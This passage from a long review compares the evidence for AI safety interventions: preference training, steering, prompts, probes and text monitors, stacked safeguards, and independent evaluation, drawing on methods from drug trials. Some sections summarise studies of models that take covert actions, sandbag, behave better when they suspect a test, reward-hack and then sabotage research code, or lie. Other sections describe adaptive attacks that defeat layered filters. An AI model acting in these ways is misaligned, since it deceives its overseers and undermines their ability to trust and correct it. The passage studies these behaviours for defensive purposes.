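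At full strength, adapters increased refusals of harmless requests that look harmful by 10 to 18 points, somewhat more than the prompts did, and made the model worse at coding and using tools. Part of their advantage may therefore come from making the model refuse more readily. A developer can turn an adapter's strength up or down, so the fairest test would be to adjust it until the model refuses as many harmless requests as it does with the prompt, and then compare how often attacks succeed.

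I would also like to see the prompt repeated near the user's latest message, which adds almost no overhead and might fix much of the prompt's weakness in long contexts.

The grading is also a concern because Opus 5 both wrote the training documents and judged many of the misalignment tests. The effects were smaller and less consistent in the three other model families. The study also had no preference-training arm, so it doesn't show whether an adapter is better than DPO.

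### Why the results on prompting and steering disagree

In AxBench, prompting beat every steering method, whereas here adapters and steering beat prompting in long contexts. Much of this is because the two comparisons measured different outcomes. Goyal and Daumé point out that AxBench required models to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers even where it made no sense, and a prompt is an excellent way to request that. Resisting someone who spends ten messages wearing the model down is a different task. Prompts remained competitive against short jailbreaks, which suggests that length matters more than the choice of technique.

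The results for simple steering vectors are harder to explain. The vectors did nothing in the study by Guan and colleagues but worked reasonably well for Lowet and Kurzeja. Guan and colleagues built their vectors from safe and unsafe answers and fixed the strength in advance. Lowet and Kurzeja built theirs from requests that the model had refused or answered, then searched for the best strength. The two teams also used different models. Any of these differences could be the cause, and one experiment that tried both kinds of vector on the same model, with the same search over strengths, would probably settle it.

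### Probes against text monitors

A developer who has decided to monitor a model still has to choose between a text monitor and a probe. Guan and colleagues compared the two on answers that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave under attack.

The text monitor Qwen3Guard was more accurate on complete answers. With thresholds meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught 96.8% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 5.6% of safe ones. A probe that averaged the activations caught 98.6% but wrongly flagged 19.0%. The researchers set these thresholds using only 51 safe answers, which helps explain why the probe's false alarm rate was so far above 5%.

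The results were closer when the detectors checked answers as the model wrote them. The best probe caught 91.3% of harmful answers and raised a false alarm on 1.7% of safe ones, while Qwen3Guard caught 94.8% and raised a false alarm on 5.8%. Qwen3Guard typically raised its first alarm earlier, 3% of the way through the answer compared with 14% for the probe.

Qwen3Guard, a text monitor, needed about 760,000 times as much extra computing as that probe. Even so, it adds very roughly an eighth to the computing needed to produce the answer, because it has four billion parameters and the model it monitors has 32 billion. Many developers can afford that. The probe makes most sense for a company that runs its own model at a large scale.

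### Deception and reward hacking in commercial models

The small-model studies mostly test whether a model will help someone do harm. Developers of the most capable models also worry that a model may deceive them or sabotage their work. Three studies from late 2025 tested remedies for such behavior on models much closer to commercial products.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about written rules against deception before acting. They then measured how often it took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4%.

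That result compares a model with its earlier self, so it doesn't show whether another remedy would have worked as well. It is also seriously confounded, because the models often recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition reduced covert actions. In an invented example, a model acts covertly in 2% of cases when it suspects a test and 16% when it doesn't. If training raises the share of cases in which it suspects a test from 20% to 80%, the overall rate falls from 13.2% to 4.8% even though the model is no more honest. Awareness alone could not bring the rate in this example below 2%, so a fall to 0.4% would need some other cause as well. But nobody knows the real figures for ordinary use, and the researchers say they can't rule out that awareness explains part of the fall.

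Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) comes closer to a head-to-head comparison. The researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training process where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat and also began doing things nobody had trained it to do, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage research code.

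One remedy, ordinary RLHF on chat-style prompts, made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved as an agent. Making the safety training more varied helped, as did preventing the cheating in the first place. Inoculation prompting adds to the training system prompt a statement that cheating on these tasks is acceptable. This cut the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, even though the model cheated on more than 99% of the tasks. The model no longer seems to learn from cheating that it is the sort of model that breaks rules.

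Whether inoculation prompting succeeds therefore depends on which outcome is measured. It doesn't help a developer who wants a model that never cheats, but it is very useful for limiting the damage when a developer can't find every way the model could cheat. The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers gave the model its knowledge of cheating and chose tasks that were easy to exploit, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary training.

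Another Anthropic study that month, *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection Techniques on a Diverse Suite of Dishonest Models*, compared ways of making models honest in several settings designed to produce lies. Simple approaches did best, as they did in AxBench. These included fine-tuning models to be honest even when instructed to deceive. But a model that researchers have set up to lie may be easier to correct than one that has learned to lie in pursuit of its own goals. Anthropic's later automated-researcher study tried far more methods against deception, though on a model with only two billion parameters.

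### The evidence by question

| Question | Best evidence | Size of model | Tested in deployment? | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO is safest? | Janiak and colleagues | 7 billion | No | Moderately for DPO and PPO over KTO; very little for ORPO's last place, which probably reflects its set-up |
| Do DPO and its relatives differ once tuned? | Gorbatovski and colleagues | 3 to 14 billion | No | A lot for how much judges like the answers; not at all yet for safety |
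| Is preference training better than steering? | Guan and colleagues | 1.5 to 14 billion | No | A lot with thousands of pairs; little with a few hundred, where DPO barely trained |
| Does preference training survive later updates? | Guan and colleagues | 1.5 to 14 billion | No | Little as a general rule, because the answer depends on the model |
| Can steering safely reduce over-refusal? | Goyal and Daumé | Up to 8 billion | No | A lot as a warning about jailbreaks; little as a reason to prefer another technique |
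| Are adapters better than system prompts? | Lowet and Kurzeja | 4 to 8 billion | No | Moderately in long conversations, less so until someone matches the arms on over-refusal |
| Are probes as good as text monitors? | Guan and colleagues | 32 billion | No | Moderately on accuracy, because the thresholds rest on few answers; a lot on cost |
| Does training against scheming reduce covert actions? | OpenAI and Apollo Research | Undisclosed | No | A lot that the rate fell in tests; little on how far it would fall in ordinary use |
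| What stops reward hacking from leading to worse behaviour? | Anthropic's reward-hacking study | Undisclosed | No | Moderately that several remedies help; little on which is best |
| What makes a dishonest model honest? | Anthropic's honesty study | Undisclosed | No | Moderately that simple methods are hard to beat; little for models that learn to lie unprompted |

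## Testing combinations and pooling separate studies

Most of these studies tested interventions one at a time, but a deployed chatbot usually has several at once, such as preference training, a system prompt and an output classifier. Its developer therefore needs to know how much another intervention would add to the existing ones. Separate results are a poor guide to this because two good safeguards may stop the same failures. The developer may also have to choose between interventions that nobody has tested against each other. Medical researchers make such comparisons by combining separate studies, but AI safety studies differ so much that a small new test is usually more reliable.

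### Testing every combination

A factorial design tests every combination of the interventions. With two interventions, A and B, it has four arms. Suppose the shop's developer runs all four on a set of difficult requests and gets these failure rates:

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 20% | 10% |
| With A | 10% | 9% |

Each intervention alone halves the failures. If their effects were independent, B would also halve the failures that remain with A in place, and the chatbot would fail on 5% of requests with both. It actually fails on 9%, so adding B to A prevents only one more failure per 100 requests. Statisticians call this an interaction: the effect of one intervention depends on whether the other is present. If the developer had tested A and B only separately, each against the unprotected chatbot, she would have thought B as valuable as A and might have paid for both.

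The 5% comes from multiplying the two effects. Adding them (10 points from A and 10 from B) would predict no failures, which is rarely realistic. An analyst who reports an interaction should therefore say whether the result departs from the multiplicative or the additive prediction.

With 1,000 requests per arm, the 95% interval for what B adds to A would run from about −1.6 to 3.6 points, which would rule out the 5 points the developer had hoped for. Showing that B adds anything would take about 13,500 requests per arm, and a test that large would probably not be worth running for a gain of one point.

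Testing every combination doubles the number of arms with each added intervention, so seven interventions need 128 arms. A developer can usually manage with far fewer: the current system, the current system plus the candidate, and the current system minus each existing safeguard in turn. The last group shows whether each existing safeguard is still worth keeping. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) describes another shortcut, using software to search combinations of system prompts and content filters around one fixed model. The search found good combinations substantially faster than testing the full grid. But because such a search looks for the best combination, it may skip the arms needed to explain why that combination performed best.

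### An instruction that helped alone and hurt in company

Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, ran a real factorial test on AI email agents, which had to decide whether to follow the links in a message or block it. The security wording went into the system prompt, into the request that accompanied each email, into both or into neither. These are the shares of phishing emails that the agents caught:

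| Security wording in | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.8% | 45.1% |
| The request only | 67.4% | 71.1% |
| The system prompt only | 98.5% | 97.8% |
| Both | 85.7% | 93.1% |

On Gemini 3 Flash, security wording in the request raised detection by 14.6 points when the system prompt was neutral and lowered it by 12.8 points when it was not neutral. The average effect is a gain of 0.9 points, so a reader who saw only the average would conclude that the wording hardly matters. The interaction is −12.8 − 14.6 = −27.4 points. Part of it was unavoidable, because detection under the non-neutral prompt was already 98.5% without the security wording and could not rise by another 14.6 points, but this limit does not explain why detection fell.

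But the table gives no false alarm rates, and elsewhere in the study, agents with a security-first system prompt blocked an average of 57% of legitimate emails. The second instruction may just have made an over-suspicious agent more selective. Like any other comparison, a factorial test needs the over-refusal rate in every arm.

### Why safeguards fail together

The usual argument for stacking safeguards is that an attack has to get past all of them. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this protection depends on the safeguards failing independently. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed in the same cases. Dung and Mai examined seven alignment techniques and seven ways such techniques can fail, and tentatively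 concluded that many of the weaknesses are shared. Their analysis is theoretical, so it doesn't measure how much protection is lost.

Combining safety checks helps less when they miss the same actions. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this effect for programs that check an agent's actions before it carries them out, using 560 actions that should have been blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of these actions. Together they missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% alone, more than either judge, but the rules and one judge together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

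This is good evidence for combining different kinds of check, but a check's score on its own can be a poor guide to how much it will add to the others. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule set caught more dangerous actions by itself, but any three of the judges had already caught all of the extra ones.

Yang could not establish why the judges failed together. Some actions may be hard for any model to recognise as dangerous. Estimates of how much this explains ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on how the study measured difficulty. The test also did not include an attacker who adapted to the checks. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, layered protections have collapsed in other tests when attackers targeted each filter in turn.

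### Measuring the assembled stack

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) used adaptive attacks to test seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a weakly protected model from 2023. It measured the safeguards singly, in selected pairs and all together. One safeguard, a separate model trained to classify harmful text, cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3%. Because that left so few successful attacks for the other safeguards to stop, the researchers also tested the remaining six together.

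The best of those six safeguards allowed 65% of attacks. The researchers predicted that the stack would allow 47%, the share of harmful requests for which attacks had beaten all six separately. When they attacked the assembled stack, it allowed 57%. None of the four pairs they assembled did better than its stronger safeguard alone.

Part of the gap between 47% and 57% probably comes from chance in the attack rather than from how the safeguards interact. The attack doesn't beat the same requests every time, and two runs against the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62. With a success rate of 74% in each run, both would succeed on only about 67% of requests, even with no safeguard. Requiring success in six separate runs lowers the prediction further. Calculating a stack's strength this way therefore overstates its protection, because it credits the safeguards with some failures that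 were due to chance.

That objection doesn't apply to false refusals, because nobody was searching for harmless requests that would be refused. Tested one at a time, the seven safeguards between them refused 60 of 100 harmless requests. The assembled stack refused those 60 and 23 more. It also refused 398 of 400 requests in another harmless set, chosen because they look harmful. Two of the safeguards change how the model generates its answer, one by adding a cautious system prompt and the other by scrambling characters in several copies of the request and taking a vote. Together they produced refusals that neither produced alone.

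Vicuna is old and the thresholds were specific to this experiment, so another stack might lose much less. But the developer can't calculate that loss from separate tests, so she has to run the system she intends to release.

### When the order matters

The order of training methods can also matter, because each one changes the weights that the next one starts from. Training a model against jailbreaks and then against sycophancy may produce a different model than the reverse order. A factorial test of two training methods therefore needs five arms: neither, A alone, B alone, A then B, and B then A.

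In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) tested 417 combinations of three kinds of change to a finished model: editing facts, removing hazardous knowledge, and compressing the model so that it takes fewer computing resources to run. The order of the changes often made a large difference. Edits survived better when the researchers removed weights from the model before editing it. With compression methods that store each weight less precisely, the better order depended on the method. The models are now dated, but developers still compress models after safety training, so the compressed model is the one to test.

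The same applies to a business that customises a model. Guan and colleagues found that harmless training after DPO could undo much of the protection DPO gave. The result might have been quite different if they had done the harmless training before DPO.

### Comparing interventions that never met

Suppose one study compares A with B, another compares B with C, and nobody has compared A with C. An indirect comparison adds the two results:

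effect of A over C = effect of A over B + effect of B over C

If A prevents 8 more failures per 100 requests than B, and B prevents 6 more than C, the estimate is that A prevents 14 more than C. The uncertainties add too, as variances. With standard errors of 3 and 4 points, the standard error of the total is

√(3² + 4²) = 5 points

so the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 24. This is an expensive way to learn something. To match the precision of one direct study, both studies in the chain would have to be twice its size, which makes four times as many requests in total.

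When every study uses the same comparator, the analyst subtracts the effects instead of adding them, but still adds the variances. *Comparative efficacy and safety of antidepressant therapy for the agitation of dementia* pooled ten placebo-controlled trials of five drugs. Citalopram reduced agitation by 0.44 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.72. Sertraline reduced it by 0.08, and its interval included zero. The difference between the two drugs is 0.36, with an interval from about −0.09 to 0.81, so the trials don't establish that citalopram is better than sertraline, even though citalopram ranked first by a wide margin.

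Most new AI methods are also compared with an unprotected model. When one method significantly beat no intervention and another didn't, readers should be equally careful about concluding that the first works better.

### When the studies are too different to join

An indirect comparison assumes that the studies are alike in everything that changes the effect. Statisticians call this assumption transitivity. It often fails in AI safety, most obviously when the studies use different base models.

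Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested 11 defences on six open models, so an indirect comparison can be checked against the measured result. On a DeepSeek model, the defence PriorityGoal, which adds a safety instruction, cut the share of unsafe requests accepted from 18.1% to 7.5%, a fall of 10.6 percentage points. On a Llama model, Intention Analysis, which has the model consider the user's purpose before answering, cut it from 7.5% to 2.0%, a fall of 5.5 points.

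If those had been two separate studies, the indirect comparison would have favoured PriorityGoal by about 5 points. That is roughly right on DeepSeek, but on Llama PriorityGoal raised the share to 25.6%, so Intention Analysis was better by nearly 24 points.

Using different attacks can distort a comparison between studies just as much. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, a filter that looks for improbable text blocked every request carrying one kind of attack and none carrying another. A study that used only the first kind would have reported a perfect defence. Graders matter too, because one that misses half of all harmful answers also halves the measured difference between two arms.

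Even the shared comparator may not be the same in both studies. "DPO" can mean a carefully tuned arm or one run with default settings, and "a system prompt" can mean almost any set of instructions.

### The antidepressant network

Network meta-analysis extends indirect comparison to many treatments at once. It uses every path through the available studies and gives more weight to precise results. Suppose a direct study of A and C finds a difference of 10 points with a standard error of 4, while the indirect estimate is 14 with a standard error of 5. Weighting each by the inverse of its variance gives

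(10/16 + 14/25) / (1/16 + 1/25) = 11.6 points

with a standard error of 3.1, smaller than either source alone could provide.

The best-known example is *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs for the acute treatment* (Cipriani, Furukawa and colleagues, 2018), which combined 522 trials of 116,477 adults with major depression. The main outcomes were whether a patient's depression score fell by at least half and whether the patient left the trial early for any reason.

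They reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. All 21 drugs beat placebo, with ratios from 1.37 for reboxetine to 2.13 for amitriptyline. If 35% of patients improved on placebo, those ratios would mean that 42% improved on reboxetine and 53% on amitriptyline. Differences between the drugs were smaller, and most were uncertain.

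Cipriani and colleagues tested the assumptions they relied on. They compared the trials' patients and methods to see whether the trials were similar enough to combine. They also checked whether direct and indirect evidence agreed wherever the network formed a closed loop. For the first outcome, they found disagreement in 17 of 219 loops.

They also found that, in head-to-head trials, the same drug looked about 1.18 times as effective when it was the new treatment as when it was the older comparator. Adjusting for this shrank the differences between drugs. Readers of AI papers should worry about a similar bias, because safety researchers have the same incentive to favour the new method and nobody blinds them to which arm is theirs.

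*Efficacy of New Generation Antidepressants*, a critique of the team's earlier analysis of 12 drugs, argued that the differences the analysis found seemed illusory and cited evidence that selective reporting is especially harmful in such a network. If researchers publish only the favorable trials of one drug, the bias spreads to every comparison that passes through that drug.

Anyone with an open model can run a missing comparison, often within a day, whereas doctors can't restart a trial with the same 1,000 patients and a different drug. A network of safety studies would therefore be most useful for showing which comparisons are missing. Pooling makes more sense for results that are hard to repeat, such as those from randomised rollouts, once enough of them exist.

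### What a review of safety interventions would need

In a systematic review, researchers search for all the evidence on a question, following rules they set in advance. Without such rules, a reviewer can remember the studies that support a favourite method and overlook the rest. Cipriani and colleagues published their protocol, screened 28,552 records, and had pairs of researchers select studies independently. A review of safety interventions would need similar rules that cover preprints, conference papers and developers' own safety reports, set start and end dates, and define what counts as a comparison.

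It would also need unpublished results. If 40 teams test a useless intervention at the 5% significance level, about one will find a significant benefit by chance. If only that team publishes, reviewers will find a single study, and it will report a benefit. The antidepressant team found 86 unpublished trials in registries and on company websites, and also asked every manufacturer for its data.

AI safety has no comparable registry. Developers must have tried and dropped many interventions without reporting them. Even a short list of what failed, on which model and by how much, would be valuable. Reviewers could start by asking for such a list and by treating preregistered studies that were never published as a sign that evidence is missing.

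Reviewers can pool studies only if the studies share some outcomes, measured on at least one common set of requests. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) examines whether a defence against one risk changes a model's exposure to others, including bias and loss of privacy. That possibility is a good reason to measure a few risks that the intervention wasn't meant to affect. When a study reports several measures of the same thing, reviewers need a fixed order of preference. Cipriani and colleagues had one for depression scales, which prevented them from choosing whichever scale gave the neatest result.

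Finally, the review should grade its certainty. The antidepressant team used GRADE, which rates evidence from high to very low and lowers the rating for problems such as biased methods, conflicting results, imprecision, and studies that don't match the question. The team had more than 500 double-blind trials but rated the evidence for comparisons between antidepressants only moderate to very low. By that standard, the evidence that DPO beats steering might rate as moderate for small open models when the developer has thousands of preference pairs. For the largest commercial models it would be very low, because nobody has published the test.

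### How soon the evidence expires

Cipriani and colleagues began work in March 2012 and published in April 2018. Their results were still useful because antidepressants such as sertraline had not changed in that time. A review of AI safety interventions that took six years would describe models that no one uses anymore.

The spread of results across models gives a rough idea of how much an intervention's effect could change on a new model. Zhang and colleagues tested Intention Analysis on six models. It lowered the acceptance of unsafe requests by about 9 points on average, but the effect ranged from a 24.5-point fall to a 4-point rise. The standard deviation across models was about 10 points, some of which was due to sampling error.

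Suppose a large study on last year's model found that an intervention prevents 10 failures per 100 requests, with a standard error of 2. If effects vary between models with a standard deviation of 10, the standard error for a new model is

√(2² + 10²) = 10.2 points

A retest with about 350 requests per arm would have a standard error of around 3 points, and should get 92% of the weight when the developer combines the two results. Successive versions of one model probably differ less than models from different companies. But even if the standard deviation between versions were only 3 points, the small retest should still get more weight than the large old study.

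When Yang collected the judges' verdicts again with newer models, the pattern of shared failures held up better than the miss rates. One judge's miss rate rose from 6.8% to 17.0%, although the instructions had also changed slightly. Two model judges still tended to fail together, while the rules and a judge failed almost independently. A developer could reasonably follow the advice to mix different kinds of check while disregarding the original miss rates.

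She also needs to know which model she is testing. In 50 of 112 batches for one judge, the provider served a version that Yang hadn't requested, and in most of those batches the only sign was a version name recorded with each call.

The retesting an intervention needs depends on what it acts on. In the study by Alotaibi and Ahmed, the safeguards that read only the user's request blocked the same share of attacks on Vicuna and Llama 2. A probe that reads activations blocked none of one set of attacks on Vicuna but 49% of a similar set on Llama 2.

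| Intervention | What makes the old result doubtful | A cheap way to renew it |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | New attacks or different customers | Run it on fresh requests, which needs no answers from the model |
| System prompt | A new model | Run the new model with and without the prompt on a few hundred shared requests |
| Steering or a probe | A new model, whose activations differ | Refit it on the old training examples, then run the same short test |
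| Preference training | A new base model | Train one small arm with the safety data and one with ordinary data |
| The whole stack | A change to any part | Run the stack with and without its most expensive safeguard |

An input classifier can stay accurate but stop being useful if the new model refuses the same requests without it. The last row of the table gives a test for this.

Retesting takes little work only if the original team kept the requests, the code, the exact grader and the answers that experts marked. Some of the requests should be new each time, since a published set may be in the new model's training data. Adaptive attackers also have to start again on every model. If the short test gives roughly the old answer, the developer can keep using the old evidence. If the ranking has changed, she should repeat the full comparison before paying for another year of the safeguard that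 now ranks lower.

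## Who can run a comparison that others will believe

A company that sells a safeguard can retest it every month and still convince nobody, because it chooses which rivals to test against, which prompts to use and which results to publish. This doubt is reasonable, since head-to-head trials in medicine have tended to favour whichever company paid for them, often without any step that an outsider could call dishonest. The problem is harder in AI because most people with enough access to compare interventions on a leading model work for its developer, and most people with no stake in the result can only use the finished product.

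### When the maker of a drug pays for the trial

In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) took the abstracts of 30 drug-company-funded trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another, replaced the drug names with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B", and hid the doses. Two physicians who didn't know who had funded the trials then judged which drug came out ahead. They agreed every time, and in 27 of the 30 abstracts they picked the sponsor's drug. If each trial had been a coin toss, a split that uneven would happen about once in 120,000 attempts.

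Trials of the same two drugs tended to reach opposite conclusions when different manufacturers paid for them, so drug quality can't fully explain why companies tend to win the trials they pay for.

Heres and colleagues then read the full reports, looking for choices that could have helped the sponsor. The doses were the most obvious. By the mid-1990s, several studies had found that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses added side effects but no benefit. Its manufacturer ran trials at 2 to 6 mg, while some competitors' trials allowed 10 or even 12 mg. Several trials capped olanzapine too low, at 15 mg, which excluded its most effective dose of 20 mg.

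Other choices were subtler. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when companies began testing newer drugs against it, so some patients had probably tried it already without success. The reports seldom made clear whether the researchers had excluded those patients. Raising a rival's dose slowly could delay its full effect until a short trial was nearly over. In some non-inferiority trials, a drug could pass with just over 60% of its rival's effect. Reports also tended to describe favourable results in detail and put unfavourable ones in a brief sentence at the end, or leave them out.

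Heres and colleagues don't claim that these choices decided the results. Only repeating each trial without the suspect choice could show that, and they thought most of the choices were subtle rather than deliberate attempts to mislead. They also point out that company trials were often better run than independent ones. The nine trials without company funding had between nine and 113 patients per group, and many such trials are too small to find a difference, so a trial isn't necessarily useful just because the tester has no stake in the result.

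Biased trials can still be informative when rival companies have each paid for some of them. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* later combined 78 studies with 13,558 participants and found a consistent order among the three drugs, in which olanzapine beat risperidone and quetiapine, and risperidone beat quetiapine.

The same pattern appears outside psychiatry. *Randomised trials in context* describes a study of 546 registered drug trials, in which 85% of those with an industry sponsor had a favourable outcome, compared with 50% of those with a government sponsor. Among trials with a non-profit sponsor, the figure was 85% if a company had contributed and 62% if none had. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may fund the drugs most likely to work.

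Checking a trial's methods may not reveal the bias, because a trial can follow every rule of good practice and still use the comparator that is easiest to beat. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* reviewed 157 trials in leading journals. Industry-funded trials were more likely to have significant positive results and to compare the drug with a placebo or with nothing. The review cites earlier studies that found no difference in methodological quality between industry trials and others.

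Anyone could repeat the masked-abstract exercise on AI safety papers for very little money. Until someone does, we can only guess how large the bias is in those papers, but the incentives are similar to those in drug trials, and AI researchers have more settings to choose than just a dose.

### Protecting a comparison from its sponsor

Most of the choices that Heres and colleagues identified have a close equivalent in AI, and a remedy:

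| In drug trials | In a comparison of AI interventions | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The rival drug at a poor dose | The rival method at its default settings | Let the rival method's creators choose its settings |
| Patients whom the rival had already failed | Prompts that had already beaten the rival | Have someone with no stake choose the prompts |
| A generous margin for "no worse" | The same | Publish the protocol before the test |
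| Unfavourable results left out or mentioned last | A cheerful summary of a mixed result | Give the testers the right to publish everything, and open the data |
| One trial on several posters with different first authors | One test in a model's safety report, a paper and a blog post | Give each comparison a public number and cite it every time |

Heres and colleagues suggest asking the competitor to propose the dose, since a manufacturer knows its own drug best. If the shop's developer is choosing between two companies' classifiers, she could let each company set its own threshold, as long as the classifier refuses no more than 2% of harmless requests.

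A researcher can easily handicap a rival method by accident through her choice of prompts. Suppose she builds her test from the 200 address-fishing requests that got past the current classifier last month. The current classifier will fail on all 200, because she chose requests it had missed. A new classifier that is no better overall but makes different mistakes might catch 150 of them and look far better.

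Funding matters because a tester who depends on a company will hesitate to displease it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that many AI assessors are small organisations that depend financially on the companies they assess. Some of their staff may hold shares in those companies or hope to work for them. The paper cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen as a warning. The firm earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

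The tested company can still pay for the comparison, as long as it can't withdraw the money if it dislikes the results. It could pay the whole fee before the test begins, or contribute to a fund that someone else spends. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes one such contribution, a grant of $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to the Alignment Project. OpenAI says that its money has no influence on which projects the fund chooses. The UK AI Security Institute created the fund, which totals more than £27 million and typically gives each project £50,000 to £1 million. A grant of that size would pay for a very good comparison on open models. It wouldn't be enough for one on a frontier model, because the researcher would also need the developer to provide access.

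Someone also has to choose the question, and a sponsor can choose one it already knows the answer to, even if the trial is fair in every detail. Heres and colleagues give the example of a trial on weight gain that compares a drug known to have little effect on weight with one known to increase it. Companies can also avoid awkward questions. *The Effects of Industry Sponsorship on Comparator Selection in Trial Registrations* looked at drug trials for neuropsychiatric conditions in children. Of 84 drugs, 61 had been studied only by industry or only by others. Only 15% of the trials for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder compared one active drug with another, and none of the 47 autism trials did.

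An AI company that knows its filter handles single questions well and long conversations badly can get a favorable result by testing only single questions. It is better to let the people who will use the result choose the main outcome. If the creators of the rival methods can't agree on one, each can nominate an outcome and the report can give both. A dated, public protocol then stops anyone from changing the question later, and it also helps the statistics.

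The testers also need the right to publish regardless of the result. A company has good reason to see the report first, since it might contain a working jailbreak or a trade secret. The company should have a fixed period, say 30 days, to ask for such details to be removed, but it should not be able to change the conclusion or delay publication until after the product launch.

A conflict of interest remains after it is disclosed, but disclosure helps readers who can see the data decide where to look harder. For a comparison of interventions, the data includes the prompts, every answer, the grades, the tuning logs and the code used to build each arm. Few readers will ever open the data, so the best protection is for a second team with different funding to repeat the comparison.

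### Why deep access and independence conflict

Most of these protections require only money and patience, but access requires the developer's permission. Business Standard reports that Anthropic's guidance on evaluations distinguishes observational tests, which examine how a model behaves, from causal tests, which assess whether a particular intervention changed that behaviour. Anyone with an account can run an observational test, but a causal test requires the same model with and without the intervention. Testing a filter this way requires an account with the filter switched off, while testing preference training requires an earlier copy of the model, the preference data, the training code and a great deal of computing power.

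People who get that far inside a company soon stop looking independent. They sign confidentiality agreements and share offices with the staff, and the company can end their access. Those who refuse such terms avoid these constraints but can test only what the company sells. Experts without ties to the company are also hard to find. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that anyone with the necessary expertise has probably crossed paths professionally with the people they would be assessing.

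Dividing the work between the developer and an outside team would ease the conflict. The outside team would write the protocol and choose the prompts. The developer's engineers would build the arms, since only they can, and hand them over labelled A, B, C and D. The outside team would send the prompts, grade the answers and give the results to a third party before learning which arm was which. They would then pick one arm at random and inspect its code and training logs to check that it differed from the others only as described.

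The developer could still sabotage a rival method by building it badly. To prevent this, the method's creators would have to supply the settings, and the outsiders would need to see how many versions of each arm the engineers had tried. The developer could also refuse to take part. If it did take part, it would give up control of the result but keep its model's weights on its own computers. None of the arrangements below goes this far.

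Openness also conflicts with keeping a test useful. Others need to see the prompts to check whether they are fair, but developers can train on any prompts that are published. Testers usually compromise by publishing prompts after retiring them. Having a second team check the current prompts in confidence would also help.

### Developers, alone and in pairs

Most of what we know about interventions on large commercial models comes from the developers' own studies, including those on deception and reward hacking. Developers have complete access to their models, and they do publish unflattering results. But they also control the question, the protocol and the decision to publish, and outsiders usually can't repeat the work. Heres and colleagues' advice to read past the abstract applies here too. For example, Anthropic's public summary of its automated-researcher study made the downsides of the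 fixes sound smaller than the paper did.

In 2025, OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Each company gave the other temporary access with relaxed safety filters, as Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports, and they published their findings at the same time.

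Sponsor bias does not fully explain what Anthropic and OpenAI found when they tested each other's models. Anthropic found that o3 was better aligned than its own models, although GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 readily helped with simulated requests for drug synthesis and biological weapons. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time in tests for false claims, and that some jailbreaks worked better on them than on its own models. The o3 result is probably the most credible in the exchange, because a finding that goes against the tester's interest deserves extra weight.

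Even so, Anthropic admitted that its set-up may have disadvantaged OpenAI's models, particularly in tasks that used external tools. This is like giving the rival drug at a poor dose, and probably as innocent, since engineers build test software around the models they know. If each company had also run the other's test software on its own models, the results would have shown how much the set-up mattered.

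The exchange also showed how fragile this kind of access is. Soon afterwards, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access in a dispute over terms of use, which both companies said had nothing to do with the tests. The tests compared finished models. Relaxed filters gave each company a better view of the other's model, but neither company ran the same model with and without a particular intervention. Two companies willing to cooperate this far could also each build one arm of such a comparison to the other's specification.

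### Government institutes

A company can't cut the budget of a taxpayer-funded institute. The UK AI Security Institute can also publish large studies under its own name, such as the one by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. But it and its American counterpart need a company's agreement to test its models before release, so the company can still withdraw access.

The British institute now directs research money from OpenAI through the Alignment Project, and it may also have to judge OpenAI's models. The grant goes to researchers rather than to the institute's own testers, so the risk to its independence seems slight, but the institute should disclose the grant whenever it reports on an OpenAI model.

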